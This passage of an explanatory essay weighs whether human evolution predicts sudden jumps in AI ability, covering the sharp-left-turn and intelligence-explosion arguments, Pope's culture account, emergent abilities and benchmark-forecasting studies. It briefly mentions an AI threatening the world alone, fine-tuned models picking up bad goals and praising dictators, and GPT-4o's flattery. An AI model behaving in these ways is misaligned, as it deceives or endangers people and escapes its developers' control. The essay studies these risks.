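The comparison with evolution helped researchers decide what to look for. Hubinger and colleagues had drawn on it before the CoinRun experiment, and Langosco and colleagues also use it to explain their results. But the comparison did not lead anyone to predict that training models on insecure code would make them express admiration for dictators. Researchers also could not have used it to predict which control group would stay well behaved, or that permission to cheat would limit the damage.

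The comparison with breeding is more specific. Zhang and colleagues have measured something in language models that is roughly comparable to genetic covariance. They found that the more the model's internal activity on the training examples overlapped with its activity on the test questions, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the two. If this holds for other behaviours, developers could estimate before training which habits are likely to change together.

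People changed their surroundings for thousands of years, came to understand what selection had favoured, and invented contraception. No experiment with AI has yet reproduced this process, and humans are still the only example of it. The CoinRun agent could not redesign its levels, and the fine-tuned language models mostly answered questions that researchers had written. Such experiments can show that a model has picked up the wrong goal or a bad habit, but not what it would do after a long period of inventing new options for itself.

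## Sudden gains in ability, in human history and in language models

People who expect AI abilities to jump usually cite what happened after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, at least five million years ago. Human brains have since grown to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but technology took off much later. A reader commenting on Jan Kulveit's post *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* dates the first stone tools to about 2.5 million years ago, the first fires made by hominids to 1.5 million, *Homo sapiens* to 300,000, farming to 12,000 and writing to 6,000. On a one-metre line representing the time since the first stone tools, farming would begin 5 millimetres from the end, and the Moon landing would fall in the last fortieth of a millimetre.

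Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), uses this history to argue for the sharp left turn. He notes that humans with machines now far outdo every other species in airspeed, altitude and the weight of cargo they can carry, although evolution never selected them for building rockets. He expects some AI to generalise in the same way, from its training to physics, biotechnology and psychology, until it could threaten the whole world more or less alone.

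Like Yudkowsky, he expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its goals. A system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many kinds of training, but nothing comparable moves its goals towards the ones its developers prefer. The AI's abilities could improve suddenly without it redesigning itself, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to rewire their own brains.

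Soares admits that most of the advance warning he expects is evidence people have already seen, so anyone who doubts him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. Neither good behaviour in present models nor high scores on moral questions would change his mind. Trend data can therefore test whether AI abilities have jumped so far, but can't do much to test his prediction.

### What the growth of the brain suggests

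In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had used hominid history to address the narrower question of whether each further gain in intelligence gets harder to achieve.

His argument starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation improved its wiring so that it could do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking no longer helped an animal reproduce, selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so the improvements in wiring must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists know a similar effect from lighting. When lamps become more efficient, people may buy so much more light that their total spending on it rises.

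If enlarging an early hominid's brain had been enough to make a human, selection could have done it quickly, because the size of an organ is easy to change. Yudkowsky, in *New report*, therefore describes the fourfold growth in brain size as evidence of rising returns, not as a measure of how much intelligence comes from size.

He also sees no sign that progress slowed. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. (Both took something like two million years.) If steady pressure from a blind process kept producing smarter hominids, he reasons, a mind that could improve itself would progress faster and faster. His example is computer chips. If human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months, engineers who run on those chips would need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for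 the third. The series adds up to 36 months, by which time the speed would be infinite. He does not believe the speed would become infinite, but he thinks progress would accelerate.

The record of brain evolution shows that returns on intelligence did not collapse on the way to humans, but it contains no case of a mind redesigning itself. It also shows brains growing gradually. As Yudkowsky himself notes, all the technology in recorded history came from brains of essentially the same design, so something other than better brains must explain why technology advanced so fast.

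One possibility he considers is that humans crossed a threshold when they became able to accumulate knowledge. A species can cross such a threshold only once, so the human leap would be no reason to expect another. But he suggests that humans may have barely crossed it. AI systems could copy themselves and transfer whole skills, which people can't. He then concedes that going from accumulating nothing to accumulating a little might matter more than all later improvements.

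### Pope's explanation of the human leap

In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes pass to the next generation. Humans began to use culture to pass on part of what they had learned. Pope thinks this one-time gain explains the whole leap in human ability.

He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, so one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning reaches the next generation, he estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this account, human brains had been improving smoothly, not suddenly, and the improvement mattered much more once people could pass on some of what they learned.

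AI training has no such waste to remove. To reproduce the human case, a developer would have to give an inner learner billions of times as much computation as the outer process that shapes it, let it run without supervision, and delete it after each outer step. Researchers have tried training in two nested loops, but with a far smaller imbalance. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and a later paper reported about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop's work.

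Developers usually start each new model from scratch, which looks like a smaller version of the same waste. Pope replies that reusing the old work would add little, because each leading model uses several times as much computing as the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used 11% as much as the newest.

He doesn't rule out rapid progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or gather new training data faster than human scientists can. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture and easier to study beforehand. For instance, developers could pick an alignment technique and a recent capability advance at random and measure whether the advance weakens the technique.

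### Whether culture was new

Pope's account depends on the claim that other animals had almost no way to pass on what they learned, which Kulveit calls something between speculative and wrong. Young animals imitate their parents, and some parents teach. Beavers leave dams for their offspring. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two brain regions fire both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it, and these neurons look like a mechanism for copying. Kulveit asks why, if passing on knowledge was so valuable and animals had already evolved ways to do it, it took so long for any species to gain the advantage.

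He suggests that ideas began to evolve. Once a habit or technique spread from each brain to more than one other on average, it could persist and improve without genetic change. That would have started a second search process, which led to fire, language and trade. Nobody knows what started it. Kulveit imagines a spell of exactly 128 bits that gives anyone who repeats it a large advantage. A species might have had ample capacity to pass on the spell long before anyone discovered it. Its progress would then be far more abrupt than if that capacity had grown gradually.

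One reader objected that without symbolic language, none of the animal channels can carry general knowledge about the world. Another replied that symbolic language is the sort of thing that could arrive suddenly. A third argued that Neanderthal stone tools hardly changed in half a million years, whereas human technology has accelerated along with population. Neanderthals were less static than this suggests, since they learned to make glue from birch bark, but the contrast with later humans is real.

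People also disagree about when the leap happened. The reader who supplied the timeline thinks early *Homo sapiens* had only a moderate advantage over other hominids and that the sharp change came with farming. Farming began independently in six places, which suggests a common cause, such as the steadier climate after the last ice age, more than a single lucky invention.

A gradual change in copying could have had abrupt effects. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes experiments by Lewis and Laland in which the usefulness of culture rises very steeply with the accuracy of copying. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first mistake comes, on average, at the tenth learner. At 95% it comes at the twentieth. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain, so a species whose copying improved steadily would accumulate little culture for a long time and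 then a great deal.

Kulveit also doubts that AI avoids comparable waste. If someone explains a new idea to GPT-4 and then opens a new chat, the model retains nothing of it. This is a better objection to Pope than the one about animals, because it concerns AI systems themselves. The waste is smaller than evolution's, since the model keeps what it learned in training and loses only what it learned in use. If developers found a good way for models to keep this too, abilities might rise quickly for a reason much like the one Pope gives for humans.

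### Whether a known cause removes the evidence

Pope concludes that if we understand why the human leap happened, and the cause is missing from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI progress.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, defends the analogy. He objects that this standard would rule out most comparisons with history, since people understand much about why past events happened. He also thinks Pope's two routes to rapid progress closely resemble culture. He compares AI systems that improve AI research to people working out how to teach others, and AI systems that seek out data to people writing textbooks for their children.

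His best argument is that if civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, with steady gains throughout, people would cite that as a reason to expect steady progress in AI. An observation can count as evidence for one side only if its absence would have counted for the other, so the leap that did happen must be some evidence for jumps in AI.

How much the human leap tells us about growing minds in general depends on how fully Pope has explained it. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that growing minds generally tend to jump in ability. If such minds do, a leap in human history was, say, 90% likely. If they don't, evolution's waste of learning might still have made one 60% likely. Learning about the human leap should then raise the person's confidence from 50% to 60%. But if that waste made a leap 90% likely either way, the person's confidence should stay at 50%, as Pope says.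 Kulveit's doubts about the cause are therefore a reason to count the human leap as evidence, but only as weak evidence.

### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave another reason not to extrapolate from humans. He expected a "slow takeoff", in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. (That means growth of 19% a year, which is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's scenario.) He reasoned that someone would build a slightly worse version of a transformative AI before anyone built the real thing.

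Christiano expects AI's usefulness to improve steadily, because developers aim at usefulness all along. The chimpanzee seems to be a counterexample to steady improvement, because it is a slightly worse version of a human and has no technology. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, which require abilities that overlap only a little with the ones a chimpanzee needs. Selection also doesn't favour a trait because it would help distant descendants, and a discovery that benefits a whole group may barely help the individual who makes it. When selection began to favour the abilities behind technology, simple changes could improve them quickly.

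*Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives this explanation a 45% chance of being the main reason other animals lack advanced culture. It gives a 40% chance that culture is of little use to animals without other human skills, and a 15% chance that they could not have acquired it. It also expresses doubt that developers would avoid evolution's oversight. Researchers, for example, dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. An insight that arrives late may also have a larger effect, because more computing power is available by then.

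A reader of that post thought simple changes would obviously make chimpanzees much better at culture, since humans evolved somehow. For this reader, the important question for AI is whether people would fail to find such changes.

Christiano's argument gives reason to expect steady change only in the abilities that developers measure and try to improve. He says that a technology's features often change rapidly when nobody is optimising them. The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update was one such feature.

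### Why the arrival of intelligence is weak evidence

Some writers argue that human-level AI can't be very hard to build, since evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence about how often intelligence evolves.

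Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose a trillion planets have life, and we initially think it equally likely that intelligence evolves on all of them or on one in a million. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we should reason as though we were picked at random from the observers who exist. In either case, every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so the odds remain even. Under the *self-indication assumption*, we should also favour possibilities in which more observers exist. The first case has a million times as many civilisations, so it becomes a million times as likely as the second. Some people think this settles a question about biology using almost no biological evidence.

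For anyone who rejects the second assumption, Shulman and Bostrom cite facts that the selection of observers does not guarantee. Octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent, although their last common ancestor had a very simple nervous system. This suggests that evolution can get some way towards intelligence without extraordinary luck, though the final step from such animals to humans might still be hard. They conclude that human-level intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve, but that the record rules out enough of the ways it could be hard to make human-level AI somewhat more credible.

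The timing of events also bears on Yudkowsky's claim that hominid progress did not slow down. The physicist Brandon Carter and later Hanson studied what happens if intelligence needs several steps that would each normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, they tend to be spread evenly over the planet's history, even if some are much harder than others. With five such steps over 4.5 billion years, the chance that any of the first four falls within five million years of the last is only about 0.4%. So probably at most one change in the human line since it split from the chimpanzees' was such a step, and observer selection doesn't explain away the steady growth of hominid brains.

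### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Researchers can watch language models improve, which nobody could do with hominids. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of problems such as three-digit addition, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion. In Google's LaMDA models, the same jump came at 68 billion.

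Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, which processes text only from left to right. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same kind of design and 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers had misjudged what would come next, even though they had studied the trend closely.

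*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. One requires the output to match the right answer exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first.

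Suppose an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each token | Perfect answers, 10 tokens | Perfect answers, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
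| 0.60 | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

When a model's accuracy per token rises from 0.8 to 0.95, its chance of getting all ten tokens of a ten-token answer right rises from 11% to 60%. For a 50-token answer, that chance is negligible until the model is nearly perfect on each token. Lewis and Laland's result about copying also comes from multiplying probabilities in this way.

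Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they scored answers by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly. They also asked small models enough questions to detect rare successes, and found that the models did better than chance. By choosing suitable scores, they even made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

The choice of score doesn't explain every sudden gain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports tasks on which models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss on ordinary text fell below a threshold, even under smooth scores. Jumps that appear only under an exact score can also matter to users, because a program with one wrong token may not run. Tracking a smoother score makes such jumps easier to foresee.

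### Forecasts from smaller models

Developers have good reason to forecast abilities, because training a large model is too expensive to repeat. In a passage that Pope quotes, OpenAI reported that it could predict "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, including its final loss and its success on a set of programming problems, from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. On a test called hindsight neglect, however, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. In the test, a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, even if it turned out badly.

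Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, measured the errors of such forecasts across many models. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast the scores of two models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They first predicted each model's loss on the correct answers to a task, then converted that loss into accuracy. They based these forecasts on small models that took 1% of the computing needed to train the two large ones.

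| Forecast | Size of the extrapolation | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Owen, average over BIG-Bench Hard | 10 times the computing | 6 on average |
| Owen, individual BIG-Bench tasks | 10 times the computing | 18 on average |
| Bhagia and colleagues, four multiple-choice tasks | From small models using 1% of the computing | 2 at most |
| Bhagia and colleagues, four other tasks | From small models using 1% of the computing | 6.9 on average |

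Owen's figures show how much averaging helps forecasters. A forecaster who is 18 points too high on one task and 18 too low on another still gets the average of the two right. For a similar reason, the average fitness of Lenski's *E. coli* was easier to predict than their use of citrate.

In 2024, Schaeffer and another group of colleagues described a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests. A model's accuracy depends on how the probability it gives the right option compares with the probabilities it gives the specific wrong options listed. The probability of the right answer rises fairly predictably with model size, but the probability of a plausible wrong answer may rise too, so a forecaster has to predict both.

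Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of the cases they reanalysed, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

Fine-tuning may give some warning of an ability that ordinary tests do not yet detect. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small models a little further on a task they could not do. The ability then appeared in smaller models than it otherwise would have, and in smaller ones still when the researchers used more examples. They used this shift to estimate when models without the extra training would acquire the ability. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether it would be present in models trained with up to four times as much computing. That gives little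 warning, because each new generation of models may use ten times as much. The researchers also had to know which ability to look for.

### The trend up to September 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The best score therefore rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimates that progress became about 90% faster around April 2024. The index has risen faster since then, but it does not show a sudden jump from one level to another.

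METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before a model fails half the time. Most of these values are from its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026):

| Model | Release | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
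| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could manage at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. So no one can tell whether the latest part of the curve is bending up or down.

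Small error rates compound over long tasks, as they do over long answers. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the error rate, to 0.5%, doubles that to 138 steps. Steady progress in reliability can therefore produce rapid growth in the length of tasks a model can finish.

Even with this fairly smooth trend, a cautious forecaster would have guessed too low. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of the tasks models could complete doubled about every seven months. Someone who extended that rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have expected just over 3 hours by February 2026, about a quarter of the length METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6. Since 2024 the doubling time has been closer to three or four months.

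Experts who forecast benchmark scores directly have often guessed too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had forecasters predict scores a year ahead. As he reported in *AI Forecasting* (2022), they expected the best model to solve 12.7% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but it solved 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They came closer on two computer vision tests, with one result slightly above the forecast and the other below it.

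The Forecasting Research Institute found the same tendency over a longer period. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a 2.3% chance. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

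These errors were mostly about speed, since the forecasters knew which abilities they were being asked about. An index built from known tests can't reveal an ability that none of them covers. It can also hide a sudden gain in an ability that is covered. If a model went from 0 to 100% on one of 40 benchmarks, its plain average across them would rise by only 2.5 points. Emergent misalignment would not have shown up in either Epoch's index or METR's measurements, because neither tests how a model behaves after someone fine-tunes it on insecure code.
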